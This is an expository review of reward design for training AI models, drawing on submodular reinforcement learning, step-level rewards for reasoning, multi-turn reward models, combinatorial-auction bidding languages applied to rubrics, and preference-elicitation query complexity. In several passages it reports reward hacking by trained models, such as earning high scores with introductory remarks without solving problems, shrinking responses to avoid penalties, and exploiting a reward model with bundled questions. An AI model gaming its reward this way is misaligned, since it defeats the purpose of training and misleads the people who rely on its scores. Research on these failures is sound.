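The method uses the language model's own probabilities to measure quality, so the score includes no human judgment of the set. On school mathematics problems, it made the selected solutions more varied but left pass@K about the same. Responses with different embeddings do not always differ in ways that help a user. Selection also cannot restore variety if training has made every response in the pool alike.

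Xu and colleagues therefore select a model's training data. For each prompt, they collect correct solutions from several models, then use the greedy algorithm to choose a small set that covers as many different features as possible. Coverage has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee applies. They also add random noise to part of the prompt's representation, and the model learns to use this noise as a signal for which kind of answer to give. On creative writing tasks, choosing solutions at random instead lowered the variety of the trained model's stories by 3.6 to 4.6 points out of 100. The selection made less difference on mathematics and code.

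### "Once is enough" and "only if both happen"

The sum of rewards over time has the same limits as a sum over responses. Suppose a drone surveys wildlife, and its reward at each step depends only on where it is. If seeing a nest once is worth 1, the nest's location must have a reward of 1. Two visits then earn 2, even though the second shows nothing new. Halving the reward corrects the total for two visits but makes the total for one visit too low.

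Complements cause a similar contradiction. If a key and a locked box are worth something only together, picking up either one must have a reward of 0, so the rewards for picking up both also add up to 0.

Including the past in the description of the situation solves both problems, as with the curtains and the carpet. However, a yes-or-no record of visits to 20 places multiplies the number of possible situations by 2^20, or about a million. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to avoid this growth when returns diminish.

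The method rewards each step by how much value it adds, given all the places already visited. These rewards add up to exactly the value of the whole trajectory. The policy does not need the full history, because only the training signal depends on it.

In simulations, Prajapat and colleagues compared rewarding each place by its marginal value with rewarding it by its value alone. When each place was valued alone, a drone looking for gorilla nests kept returning to the densest area. A racing car rewarded for the area its camera covered stayed near the start, because standing still brought as much reward as driving. With marginal values, the drone covered more nests and the car learned to drive round the track.

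Some tasks also required a policy with memory. In a building with two rooms off a corridor, an agent without memory explored mainly one side, while an agent that could use its history learned to explore both.

The guarantees are weaker than for choosing items freely. Under certain technical conditions, the method reaches at least 1 − κ of the best possible value, where κ is the curvature. A 63% guarantee holds in a special case where the agent can move almost directly from any place to any other. But in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value. The problem is hard because an agent that moves to the most valuable nearby place may reach a dead end or miss many good places that lie beyond a poor one.

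### Rewards for whole trajectories

*Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) extends the approach to complements. The reward can be any function of the whole trajectory. For example, it can depend on the agent reaching any one of several goals, which makes them substitutes, or all of them, which makes them complements.

The algorithm solves a series of ordinary problems with additive rewards. It starts from some trajectory and constructs additive rewards whose total equals that trajectory's true value and never exceeds the true value of any other trajectory. It then finds the best trajectory under these rewards and repeats from there. In a predictable environment, the true value never falls from one round to the next, because the new trajectory's true value is at least its additive total. That total is at least the old trajectory's total, which equals the old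 trajectory's true value.

Suppose an agent can visit two of three viewpoints. A and B are worth 10 each but only 11 together, because they overlap. C is worth 6 and overlaps with neither. Adding the separate values makes A and B the best pair. Starting from that trajectory, the algorithm gives A a reward of 10, B its marginal value of 1, and C a reward of 6. With these rewards, the best choice is A and C, worth 16.

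This works less well for complements. If the current trajectory contains neither the key nor the box, the additive reward for each is its value alone, which is zero. The agent then has no reason to collect either, so it may never discover that they are valuable together.

De Santi and colleagues measure the strength of complements with a counterpart to curvature:

c = 1 − the smallest value, over all items j, of v(j) / (marginal value of j given all other items)

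After one round, the loss is at most (2c − c²)/(1 − c) of the best possible value. If each item alone is worth at least 80% of what it adds to all the others, c is at most 0.2 and the algorithm gets at least 55% of the best value. There is no guarantee when c exceeds about 0.38. The steak and the wine are each worth 10 alone and 30 when added to the other, so c is 0.67 and the guarantee does not apply.

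A better algorithm could not remove this problem completely. De Santi and colleagues prove that, for some rewards that combine substitutes and complements, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − c of the best value unless P = NP. This is a worst-case limit, and the method did much better in their experiments. On a grid with 400 positions, it clearly beat the best policy for separate values, even when some of the rewards were pure complements with c equal to 1. But these experiments assumed that the agent already knew the true value of every trajectory and did not have to learn it by asking people.

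### Reasoning that one wrong step can spoil

A language model's input includes everything it has written so far, so it has the history that the drone lacked. What it learns depends on whether the reward uses that history and how training combines the scores for different steps.

In a proof or calculation, steps are often complements because a single error can invalidate the result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that adding step rewards maximises the expected number of correct steps, although the aim is to get them all correct. Suppose one model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently. Another gets all ten right half the time and only six right otherwise. The first averages nine correct steps and the second eight, so the first earns a higher average total reward. But the first produces a fully correct solution only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for the second.

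*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. A process reward model trained on human labels still scores each step, but the lowest score determines the credit for the response, and steps after the weakest one get no credit. When Qwen models were trained on the sum, training collapsed almost at once. In one example, the sum encouraged high-scoring introductory remarks and discouraged the steps that attempted a solution, so a model could score well without ever solving the problem. With the minimum, models performed about as well as those trained on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps.

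An average also lets good steps compensate for bad ones. If two steps score 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.55. Adding eight easy steps that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.83 without fixing the bad step, while the minimum stays at 0.2. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) found this problem on medical questions. When the reward was the average step score, it approached its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Accuracy rose and stayed above the starting level when the reward was the minimum score instead.

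The minimum also has weaknesses. It does not distinguish a solution with one bad step from one with five equally bad steps, and adding a step can never raise it. Cheng and colleagues saw some models reduce their responses to a single step or none, and changed their baseline to prevent the single-step case. Their best model also used checked final answers for a tenth of the training problems, which directly measured whether the steps had worked together.

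### Judging whole conversations

The turns of a conversation can be complements or substitutes. A question about someone's budget is useful mainly if later advice uses the answer, and asking it again adds nothing. A reward for the next reply alone may undervalue a good question or overvalue a repeated one.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that policies trained on rewards for the next turn are known to improve that turn while making the conversation as a whole worse. It also tested training over several turns with a simulated user, but the policy still exploited the reward model in some of the same ways as before, such as putting several questions into one reply. Lengthening the training episode does not correct errors in the reward model.

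Data for training a better reward model are scarce. Comparing two long conversations takes people much longer than comparing two replies, so most datasets contain pairs that differ only in the final turn. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different team from DARLING's) generated pairs that differ over several turns. They took the opening of an existing conversation and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant. In one version, hidden changes to the user's messages led the assistant to write worse replies. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to train the reward model to give the better conversation a higher overall score.

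They added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones. They tested the reward model by having it choose among two, four or eight possible replies at each of three turns. Gemini preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and its preference generally grew with the number of replies to choose from.

This is limited evidence about human values, because Gemini both wrote the training pairs and judged the results. The reward model may also learn less from these pairs about how turns interact than their length suggests. Some flaws, such as contradicting an earlier reply, involve several turns. But if one conversation is worse at every turn, adding up separate scores for the turns would also identify the better one. Pairs whose turns look equally good individually but differ in combination would test the reward model more directly.

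*InterMT* (2025) provides human judgments of conversations that contain both text and images. The judgments cover individual turns and whole conversations on nine aspects of quality, and include direct comparisons between whole conversations. Researchers can therefore check whether the scores for separate turns predict which conversation people prefer and, where they do not, look for interactions between turns.

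## Notations for stating interacting values

To correct a wrong additive score, a person has to state what combinations of outcomes are worth. Auction designers have developed notations for doing this without listing every combination.

### Bidding on bundles

*Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) defines a combinatorial auction as one in which people can bid on combinations of items as well as on single items. If the auctioneer sold the items one by one, a bidder who wants A and B only together would have to decide how much to pay for A without knowing whether they will also win B. Porello and Endriss (2010) call this the exposure problem in *Modelling Combinatorial Auctions in Linear Logic*. In the simplest combinatorial design, each bidder submits one sealed bid that gives a value for every bundle, and the auctioneer divides the items to maximize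 the total stated value. The number of bundles doubles with each extra item, so bidders need a shorter notation than a complete list.

Nisan (2000) defined and compared the main bidding languages in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*. The traveller from an earlier section can illustrate them all. The camera body and lens are worth 100 together and nothing separately, the phrasebook is worth 6, and the two guidebooks are worth 10 and 9.5 separately but only 10 together. The value of each of these three groups doesn't depend on the others, and the traveller can now take any number of items.

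The basic unit is the atomic bid, a bundle with a price, such as ({body, lens}, 100). This bid gives a value of 100 to every bundle that contains both items and 0 to every other bundle.

The OR language joins atomic bids:

({body, lens}, 100) OR ({phrasebook}, 6) OR ({first guidebook}, 10)

The auctioneer may accept any combination of these bids that don't overlap, for the sum of their prices. A bundle's value is therefore the highest total price of non-overlapping bids inside it, which is 116 for all four items. But if the traveller adds the bid ({second guidebook}, 9.5), the two guidebooks together are valued at 19.5 instead of 10.

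No choice of prices solves this, because OR bids can describe only value functions without substitutes, in which two bundles S and T with no items in common are always worth at least v(S) + v(T) together. Every OR bid has this property because the atomic bids that give S its value don't overlap with those that give T its value. They all fit inside the combined bundle, so it must be worth at least their total.

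OR bids can also describe every function with this property. The bidder submits an atomic bid for each bundle at its true value. Without substitutes, smaller bids accepted together inside a bundle never add up to more than the bid for the whole bundle.

### Stating that one item replaces another

In the XOR language, the auctioneer may accept at most one of the atomic bids, so a bundle's value is the highest price of any bid inside it. The guidebooks are now easy:

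({first guidebook}, 10) XOR ({second guidebook}, 9.5)

XOR can describe any value function in which extra items never lower a bundle's value, since a bidder can list every bundle with its price, but the list can be very long. Suppose ten items are worth 1 each and their values add up. A bundle of five items needs an atomic bid with a price of 5. If that bid named only four of the items, those four would be worth 5 instead of 4. Every bundle therefore needs its own bid, so XOR needs 1,023 bids, whereas OR needs only ten.

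The traveller has both complements and substitutes, and can combine the two languages:

({body, lens}, 100) OR ({phrasebook}, 6) OR [({first guidebook}, 10) XOR ({second guidebook}, 9.5)]

This is an OR-of-XORs bid. It has four atomic bids, while a pure XOR bid would need 11 to cover the same combinations.

OR-of-XORs can also express diminishing returns. If the first bottle of a wine is worth 10 to a bidder, the second 6 and the third 1, the bidder offers 10 for any one bottle, OR 6 for any one, OR 1 for any one. With m bottles this takes m² atomic bids. The prices must fall with each bottle, because the auctioneer always fills the most valuable offer first. If the second bottle were worth more than the first, the bid would overvalue a single bottle by giving it the second bottle's price.

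Some values require the opposite nesting, an XOR of ORs. Suppose a buyer wants as many plates as possible in a single pattern, either red or blue, and values each one at 1. The bid is (OR of all the red plates) XOR (OR of all the blue plates). With ten plates of each pattern, it contains 20 atomic bids.

OR-of-XORs would need 2,046 bids. If a red bid and a blue bid were in different XOR clauses, the auctioneer could accept both and add their prices, although a mixed set of plates is not worth that much. All the bids must therefore be in one XOR clause, with a separate bid for every set of red plates and every set of blue plates. Nisan also proves that some buyers who value each item at 1 up to a fixed total need exponentially long XOR-of-ORs bids, although OR-of-XORs can describe their values briefly.

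### Phantom items

Nisan's preferred language, OR*, covers both cases. It has the same rules as OR, but bidders may also include phantom items, which the auctioneer doesn't sell and nobody values. The traveller can write

({first guidebook, x}, 10) OR ({second guidebook, x}, 9.5)

Both bids contain the phantom item x, and there is only one x, so the auctioneer can accept at most one of them, which makes the OR of the two bids equivalent to an XOR.

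For the plates, each pair of one red bid and one blue bid gets its own phantom item, which makes 100 phantom items. A single phantom item for all 20 bids would not work, because it would also stop the auctioneer from accepting two red bids. The same method converts any nesting of OR and XOR. Endriss (2009), in *Bidding Languages*, explains that a formula with s atomic bids becomes an OR* bid with s atomic bids and at most s(s − 1)/2 phantom items, because one is enough for each pair of bids that exclude each other.

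OR* still has limits. Suppose any ten of 20 items are worth 1, and fewer are worth nothing. No atomic bid on fewer than ten real items can have a positive price, so each of the 184,756 sets of ten needs its own bid. Here is how many atomic bids each language needs for 20 items:

| What the bidder wants | OR | XOR | OR-of-XORs | XOR-of-ORs | OR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item, at 1 each | 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
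| Any one item | Impossible | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Items of one colour, ten of each available | Impossible | 2,046 | 2,046 | 20 | 20 |
| Any ten items | Impossible | 184,756 | 184,756 | 184,756 | 184,756 |

### Prices on logical formulas

Boutilier and Hoos (2001), in *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, attach prices to logical formulas instead of bundles of goods. A price on "A and B" counts when the bundle contains both, and a price on "A or B" counts once if it contains at least one. Bidders can put prices on any part of a formula, and a bundle's value is the sum of the prices whose conditions it meets. The language also has a version of XOR that counts only the more valuable of two parts.

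In one example, a shipment fits into two standard containers or one oversized container. Shipping it is worth 50, and the convenience of the oversized container is worth another 5. The bid puts a price of 50 on "both standard containers or the oversized one" and a price of 5 on the oversized container within it. The traveller's values for the guidebooks can be written the same way, with 9.5 for "either guidebook" and an extra 0.5 for the first.

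Boutilier and Hoos's notation can be much shorter than OR or OR* because several parts of a formula can use the same item. Suppose a machine can process four raw materials, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each material is worth nothing without the machine. Their notation needs four priced terms, each pairing the machine with one material. In OR or OR*, accepting a bid for the machine and one material uses up the machine, so the bidder must bid separately on every combination of materials, 15 in total. With ten materials, the bidder needs 1,023 bids instead of ten terms.

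Boutilier and Hoos also discuss clauses that require any k items from a list. One such clause would replace all 184,756 bids in the last row of the table.

### Limiting how many items interact

Another way to shorten a description is to assume that interactions involve only a few items at a time. A k-additive value function assigns a number, which can be negative, to every set of at most k items. The value of a bundle is the sum of the numbers for all the sets inside it. With k = 1 this is the additive model. With k = 2 it adds a correction for each pair:

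v(S) = sum of the single items' numbers + sum of the corrections for all pairs in S

The traveller's values fit k = 2 exactly. The camera body and lens get 0 each and a correction of +100 as a pair. The guidebooks get 10 and 9.5, with a correction of −9.5 as a pair, and the phrasebook gets 6. Unlike accepted OR bids, these terms can share items, and each one counts toward the total.

The number of parameters grows much more slowly than the number of bundles:

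| Largest interaction | 10 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 10 | 30 |
| Pairs | 55 | 465 |
| Triples | 175 | 4,525 |
| All items | 1,023 | 1,073,741,823 |

The limit on k can make the model inaccurate for substitutes. Suppose three interchangeable guidebooks are each worth 10. Each pair needs a correction of −10 to keep its value at 10. For all three, the single values add up to 30 and the corrections to −30, so a model limited to pairs gives a value of 0. Restoring the true value requires a correction of +10 for the triple. With ten guidebooks, all 1,023 nonempty sets need a nonzero number, although one XOR bid with ten entries expresses the same values.

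Generalised additive independence, or GAI, is a related model from decision theory. Instead of allowing every interaction up to a certain size, it names the groups of features that interact. The value is a sum with one term per group, and groups may overlap. For example, the value of a meal might be

v = f(dish, wine) + g(wine, dessert)

With five options for each course, f and g need 25 numbers each, 50 in total, instead of the 125 needed to value every possible meal separately. For thirty yes-or-no items in ten separate groups of three, GAI needs 70 numbers, compared with 4,525 for a model that allows every triple.

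Gambles can test whether the chosen groups are right. GAI holds if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to the combinations within each group. Suppose white wine comes with every meal and the person compares two coin flips. The first gives either fish with tart or meat with cheese, and the second gives either fish with cheese or meat with tart. Each dish and each dessert appears with white wine half the time in both gambles, so the formula above predicts indifference. Someone who thinks the dessert should suit the dish will prefer one of the gambles, and the model then needs a group that contains both dish and dessert.

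### Rubrics as bids

A weighted checklist is an OR bid in which every atomic bid contains one criterion. It can state neither complements nor substitutes between criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sums over separate groups of criteria, and each group counts only if all its criteria are met. This sum is an OR bid with larger bundles. It can express complements within a group but, like every OR bid, it cannot express substitutes. It is narrower than OR because each criterion belongs to exactly one group, while the bundles in an OR bid may overlap.

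Instructions for writing rubrics often favor the additive form. *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics by finance and legal experts, requires each criterion to test exactly one aspect. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats bundled requirements as a defect unless the rubric scores the parts separately or defines levels of credit. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) advises splitting most criteria that contain "and", and avoiding overlapping criteria so that one error isn't penalized twice. By avoiding overlap, writers remove some substitutes themselves, which makes a sum more accurate. Splitting criteria that contain "and" can make the sum less accurate, because parts that are complements then earn credit alone.

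*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to generate rubrics, and its guide makes an exception for items that are of little use separately. If a user asks for the coordinates of the Imperial Palace in Tokyo, one criterion can cover both longitude and latitude. In a bidding language this is an atomic bid on two items. The combined criterion also suits the paper's judge, which is given only the response and one criterion at a time and so cannot account for a dependence between two criteria.

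Rubric trees can state more complicated dependencies. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, breaks each task into smaller requirements, some of which it marks as critical. A node in the tree gets

- 0 if any critical requirement below it is not fully met
- the average score of its other requirements if all the critical ones are met
- 1 if all its requirements are critical and all are met

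A response to a request for five pieces of furniture can therefore earn partial credit for each piece that meets all of its own requirements. Some requirements must be met in order. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, finding the wrong paper cancels the credit for the address. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses the same scoring formula.

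A critical requirement works like the machine in Boutilier and Hoos's example, because all the other requirements at its node depend on it for their value. The gate in Yu and colleagues' reward has the same structure. Writing a gate over ten equally weighted criteria as an OR bid would take 1,023 atomic bids, while the rubric needs only one extra rule. But these trees cannot express substitutes. The formula expands to a sum of positive values, each earned only when every requirement in a particular set is met, so meeting one requirement never makes another less valuable.

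### When either criterion will do

Suppose a user needs only one way to contact a clinic. A rubric gives 3 points for a phone number, 3 for an email address and 4 for everything else. A response with the phone number and everything else meets the user's needs but scores 7 out of 10. Adding the email address raises the score to 10, so training on this rubric rewards the model for including both.

The simplest remedy is to write "gives a phone number or an email address" as one criterion worth 3 points, which assigns the points to an "or" formula. Tkachenko and colleagues' guide includes a similar criterion, which a response meets by naming any actor from a list. They also instruct the model to accept every valid method of reaching an answer.

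If the alternatives differ in value, the rubric needs an XOR instead. It might give 3 points for the phone number and 2 for the email address, but count only the higher score. Rubric authors could write this with phantom items, by giving both criteria the same label and letting only one criterion with that label earn points. The highest possible total also changes, to 7, and if the reward is still divided by the sum of all the weights, it can never reach 1.

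Graded levels can represent partial substitutes. *Alice* (2026), a German benchmark for scoring short answers, gives the example of partial credit for describing "X or Y" and full credit for "X and Y". If partial credit is worth 2, then X and Y are substitutes when full credit is worth 3, additive when it is worth 4, and complements when it is worth 5. The two levels are equivalent to assigning one value to "X or Y" and a further value to "X and Y".

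Alternatives with several parts, like the plates in two patterns, need an XOR-of-ORs bid. Suppose two methods can solve a problem and each has several steps. The rubric adds up the points for the steps within each method, then counts only the higher total. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal exams, gives an example that shows why the values need care. Question A is worth 4 points and decides whether step B, worth 6, arises at all. A candidate who defensibly answers "no" to A never reaches B. If the maximum is 10, this candidate loses marks for omitting a step that wasn't needed, but if it is 4, a shorter performance gets full marks. An XOR bid requires the examiner to assign a value to the shorter answer but doesn't determine what that value should be.

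*SoK* also warns that a judge must not pick the best-scoring path from an answer that contradicts itself. An XOR would pick that path, because it takes the maximum. All of Nisan's languages assume that extra items never lower a bundle's value. This is reasonable for goods that a buyer can throw away, but a reader cannot as easily ignore the second half of a contradictory answer. A rubric with alternative paths therefore needs a criterion or veto for contradictions.

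### Expressive enough and simple enough

Nisan describes the choice of a bidding language as a trade-off between expressiveness and simplicity. Expressiveness means that bids should be short and easy for people to write, while simplicity means that computers should be able to process them and people should be able to understand them.

Even computing what an OR bid offers for one bundle can be hard, because it requires finding the best set of non-overlapping atomic bids, which is an NP-complete problem. With XOR, the computer only has to find the highest price. Rubrics with separate groups avoid the problem because no two groups share a criterion, so the computer can add up the groups that pass. Dividing items among bidders is also NP-complete, but according to the lecture notes *Combinatorial Auctions*, heuristic methods work well in practice with many hundreds of goods and thousands of bids.

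The most expressive notation Nisan considers lets bidders submit any efficient computer program that calculates an offer for a bundle. Such programs could describe every reasonable value function briefly, but he sees no hope of an algorithm that could allocate items sensibly from them. A neural reward model resembles such a bid. It can score any response, but its weights don't list which parts are complements or substitutes, so an optimiser has to try combinations to find good ones.

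How easily people can use a notation is harder to measure. Nisan doubts that phantom items are intuitive, and suggests an interface where people enter atomic bids and mark which ones exclude each other, while software adds the phantom items. Boutilier and Hoos give a similar example with four substitutes that each provide the same basic function, worth 50, plus a small bonus of their own. The obvious OR* bid lists all 15 combinations. A more compact one needs only eight atomic bids, but the simple reason behind the values is harder to see in it than in a formula with five prices.

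Detailed notations also take time to fill in. The trees in *Mind2Web 2* have 50 nodes on average and as many as 603. Creating the tasks and their scoring programs took at least 1,000 hours of human work, or nearly eight hours per task, even though a language model drafted the programs. People stating their own preferences may put in much less effort, like the students who seldom reported that two courses were worth more or less together.

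## What each kind of question can find out: query complexity

People can answer questions and let a program work out their values, instead of writing those values down in a bidding language. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, point out that nobody can simply state a formula for everything they want. It is much easier to say what one particular holiday would be worth.

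The query complexity of a task is the number of questions the best method needs in the worst case. It depends on the kinds of questions allowed, what is already known about the person's values, and whether the goal is to learn all of those values or only enough to make one good choice. Researchers usually call a task easy if the number of questions grows polynomially with the number of items, for example with its square, and hard if it grows exponentially. Most of the theory assumes that answers are exact and honest and that extra items never lower a bundle's value.

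### One special bundle among 184,756

Blumrosen and Nisan's *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* gives a simple example of a hard case. Suppose 20 items are worth 2 each and their values add up, except that one particular bundle of ten is worth 22 instead of 20. A program can search for this bundle with value queries, but every other bundle of ten is worth exactly 20, so each answer of 20 rules out only one of the 184,756 candidates. In the worst case, the program has to query all but one of them before it can infer that the last is the special one. At ten seconds per question, this would take about three weeks without a break.

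A single demand query finds the special bundle. If every item costs 2.10, that bundle costs 21 and leaves a surplus of 1, while any other bundle costs more than it is worth, so the person chooses the special one.

Missing the special bundle loses little value here, but in other cases it can lose all of it. Suppose any bundle of eleven or more items is worth 1, any bundle of nine or fewer is worth nothing, and only one bundle of ten is worth 1. Someone with room for only ten items gets nothing without that bundle, and finding it with value queries is just as hard as before. Similarly, when people rate an AI system's responses one at a time and a response is valuable only if it has a particular combination of features, ratings of responses without that combination may give no evidence that it matters.

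### Replacing one kind of question with another

A program can replace a value query with a moderate number of demand queries. To find out what an item adds to a bundle (its marginal value), the program can make the bundle free, price every other item too high to buy, and vary the price of the item itself. The person takes the item only if its price is below its marginal value. If values are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, halving the range of possible prices ten times gives the exact answer. The value of a 20-item bundle is the sum of what each item adds to the ones before it, so finding it takes at most 200 demand queries.

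Blumrosen and Nisan work out how many questions of one kind can stand in for another. Here m is the number of items and t is the number of binary digits in a value:

| To find | Value queries | Demand queries |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a bundle | 1 | mt |
| The marginal value of an item | 2 | t |
| The best bundle at given item prices | Exponentially many | 1 |
| The most the person can gain at those prices | Exponentially many | mt + 1 |
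| The bundle with the most value per unit of cost | Exponentially many | Polynomially many |

The exponential entries are worst cases. For gross substitutes, polynomially many value queries can replace a demand query. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2020) proves a similar result for a version of gross substitutes with several copies of each good. The number of value queries in that result grows roughly with the cube of the number of goods.

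These counts don't include the effort of answering. The demand query in the example is easy to answer only if the person already knows which bundle is special. Otherwise they might have to think through a million bundles, doing the search in place of the program.

### Dividing items between two people

Better questions cannot solve every problem of this kind. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied how much people have to communicate to divide items among themselves in the way that gives the highest total value. In their model, each person knows only their own values, everyone is honest, and people can exchange any messages in any order.

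The main result involves supporting prices. These put a price on every bundle, possibly a different one for each person, so that

- nobody prefers another bundle, at its price, to the one they get
- no other allocation would bring in more money at these prices.

An allocation with supporting prices must be efficient. Its total value is the total surplus people enjoy plus the total they pay, and no other allocation can increase either part.

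Nisan and Segal prove the converse for communication: if a method always finds an efficient allocation, anyone who reads its messages can work out supporting prices for that allocation. To see why, we can list, for each person, all the value functions that would have led them to send the same messages in a given run. Since people reply based only on their own values, any combination of functions from these lists, one for each person, produces the same messages and the same allocation. The allocation must therefore be efficient for every such combination.

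We now set each person's price for a bundle, relative to the one they get, to the largest extra value that any function on their list gives it, so nobody prefers another bundle at these prices. If another allocation brought in more money, some combination of functions would also give that allocation a higher total value, which contradicts the previous step.

The next step shows how many prices the messages must reveal. For any value function v that the first person might have, suppose the second person's values are

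w(S) = v(all items) − v(all items except S)

If the first person gets S and the second gets the rest, the total value is v(S) + (v(all items) − v(S)) = v(all items), whatever S is. For example, if the first person values the steak and the wine at 10 each and 40 together, the second values them at 30 each and 40 together, so every allocation is worth 40.

With so many ties, changing any one value changes which allocations are efficient. If the steak alone were worth 11 to the first person, the only efficient allocation would give them the steak and the second person the wine. If it were worth 9, that allocation would be inefficient. The supporting prices must therefore match the first person's values exactly, apart from a constant.

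Since v can be any value function, the messages must be able to convey a separate number for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, which is as many numbers as the first person would need to write down all their values. For 30 items, that is over a billion. The theorem rules out packing several numbers into one by requiring that a small error in a message cause only a small error in its meaning.

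### Accepting less than the best

Two people can get at least half of the highest possible total value simply by giving every item to whoever values the full set more. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing any more than half requires communicating at least as many bits as there are bundles containing half the items. They calculate that sending this many bits for 40 items would take 164 years of continuous typing.

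The reason is similar to the problem of the special bundle. Suppose more than half the items always satisfy a person, fewer than half never do, and exactly half may or may not, depending on the items. Then only an even split can satisfy two people, and there may be just one even split that works for both. A method that guarantees more than half of the best total has to find that split whenever it exists. But describing each person's needs takes a separate yes or no for every bundle with half the items.

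With N people, the simple method guarantees 1/N of the best total. Guaranteeing more also takes exponentially many bits if there are many more items than people. Beating 1/N on average is just as hard for some probability distributions that Nisan and Segal construct, though they do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

Restrictions on people's values can make a large difference. These are the results for two people and 20 items:

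| Values | Numbers needed for the exact best | What people can achieve more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| General | At least 1,048,575 | Half of the best total |
| Submodular | At least 184,755 | 63% of the best total |
| Identical items | At least 20 | Any fixed accuracy below 100% |
| Gross substitutes | At least 20 | The exact best |

Diminishing returns alone do not make it easy to find the best allocation. Even guaranteeing more than 97.5% of the best total for 20 items takes at least 184,755 bits. But Lehmann and colleagues' greedy algorithm guarantees half of the best total using one marginal value per person per item, or 40 numbers for two people and 20 items. Blumrosen and Nisan list a later method that reaches 63% with polynomially many demand queries.

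If the items are identical, people care only about how many they get. Finding the exact best outcome still requires each person to give a value for every quantity, but an approximation needs much shorter answers. Someone who rounds their values to twenty levels needs to state only the twenty quantities at which they reach each level, whether there are a thousand items or a million.

For gross substitutes, one price per item is enough to support an efficient allocation, and a program can find such prices with polynomially many questions.

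### What follows for learning one person's values

Nisan and Segal's theorem is about several people whose values are all unknown, so it does not show that making a good choice for one person is hard. If the costs are known, a single demand query is enough. The person sees the costs as prices and names the best bundle, an answer that takes one bit per item. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) reports a related observation by Nisan about two people, one of whom has additive values. A program can ask that person for the value of each item, then offer the items to the other person at those prices. With m items, this finds an efficient allocation in m + 1 questions, however complicated the other person's values are.

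Learning all of one person's values is hard for a simpler reason. Without further assumptions, a few answers cannot determine a separate value for every bundle. This matters for a reward model, which must also score any responses produced in training that nobody has judged. The theorem is relevant if a system has to divide something limited, such as a team's working hours, among several people whose values are unknown.

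Finding the best allocation can take far fewer queries than learning even one bidder's values in full. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, a collector would pay $100 for a complete set but no more than $50 if anything is missing, and a second bidder would pay at most $50 for the whole set. The collector should get everything, since any other allocation is worth at most $100. With 20 items, 22 value queries are enough to establish this, though they leave more than a million of the collector's values unknown. Two of the queries are about the full set, one for each bidder, and the other 20 are about the collector's value for each set of 19.

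The opposite can also happen. Suppose 400 items form a grid with 20 rows and 20 columns. Any complete row satisfies the first person, and any complete column satisfies the second. Every row shares an item with every column, so these bundles can't satisfy both people at once. Suppose also that a coin flip labels each item "heads" or "tails", and that all the "heads" items together also satisfy the first person and all the "tails" items together also satisfy the second.

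Splitting the items into heads and tails satisfies both people, but a program without access to the coin flips needs more than 500,000 value queries on average to find this split. The number of queries needed also grows exponentially if the program uses demand queries with a price for each item. Yet learning each person's values approximately is easy. A model based only on the rows will predict the first person's answer correctly for almost any random bundle. But it will be wrong about the one bundle that matters most, so, as with accuracy and clarity, good average predictions can lead to a bad choice.

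### Values that a few questions can reveal

A program needs far fewer questions if the kind of structure is known in advance. Zinkevich and colleagues study formulas in which each item appears only once. The simplest ones combine items by adding values or taking the highest. For these, asking for the value of every item and every pair is enough, which takes 210 value queries for 20 items.

The traveller's books show how this works. The two guidebooks together are worth only as much as the better one, so they are alternatives. Each guidebook with the phrasebook is worth the sum of their values. The formula must therefore be

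v = max(first guidebook, second guidebook) + phrasebook

With more items, the program links every pair whose joint value equals the higher of the two individual values. If this leaves separate clusters, their values add up. If the links connect all the items, the last step of the formula is a maximum, and the program finds the clusters by linking the other pairs instead. It then repeats this inside each cluster.

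The formulas can also include a step that gives no value unless all its parts are present, like the camera body and lens. Asking about single items and pairs is then not enough, because three items that are valuable only together are worth nothing in pairs. The program first finds which bundles are worth anything, then works out how their values combine. The number of questions still grows only with the square of the number of items.

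Zinkevich and colleagues extend the method to steps that require at least k parts and count only the best l of them. One such step can express "any ten of 20 items are worth 1", which takes 184,756 atomic bids in the languages from the previous section. A program designed for such steps can learn the formula with polynomially many value queries.

If the person's values are always within δ of some formula that uses only sums and maxima, the program can still learn a formula whose error on a bundle of k items is below (6k + 1)δ. This bound grows with the size of the bundle, and for ten items it is already 61δ.

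In another easy class, a person has a list of tasks, each with its own value and set of required tools. A bundle is worth the total value of the tasks it makes possible, and several tasks can share a tool. Examples are the machine that processes four raw materials and rubric trees with critical requirements.

To find a task, the program starts with all the items and removes them one at a time, putting an item back if the bundle becomes worthless without it. The remaining items are the tools for one task. The program subtracts that task's value from later answers and repeats the search. With 30 items and ten tasks, this takes roughly 300 value queries instead of more than a billion. The method requires tasks to have positive values, so it cannot handle substitutes.

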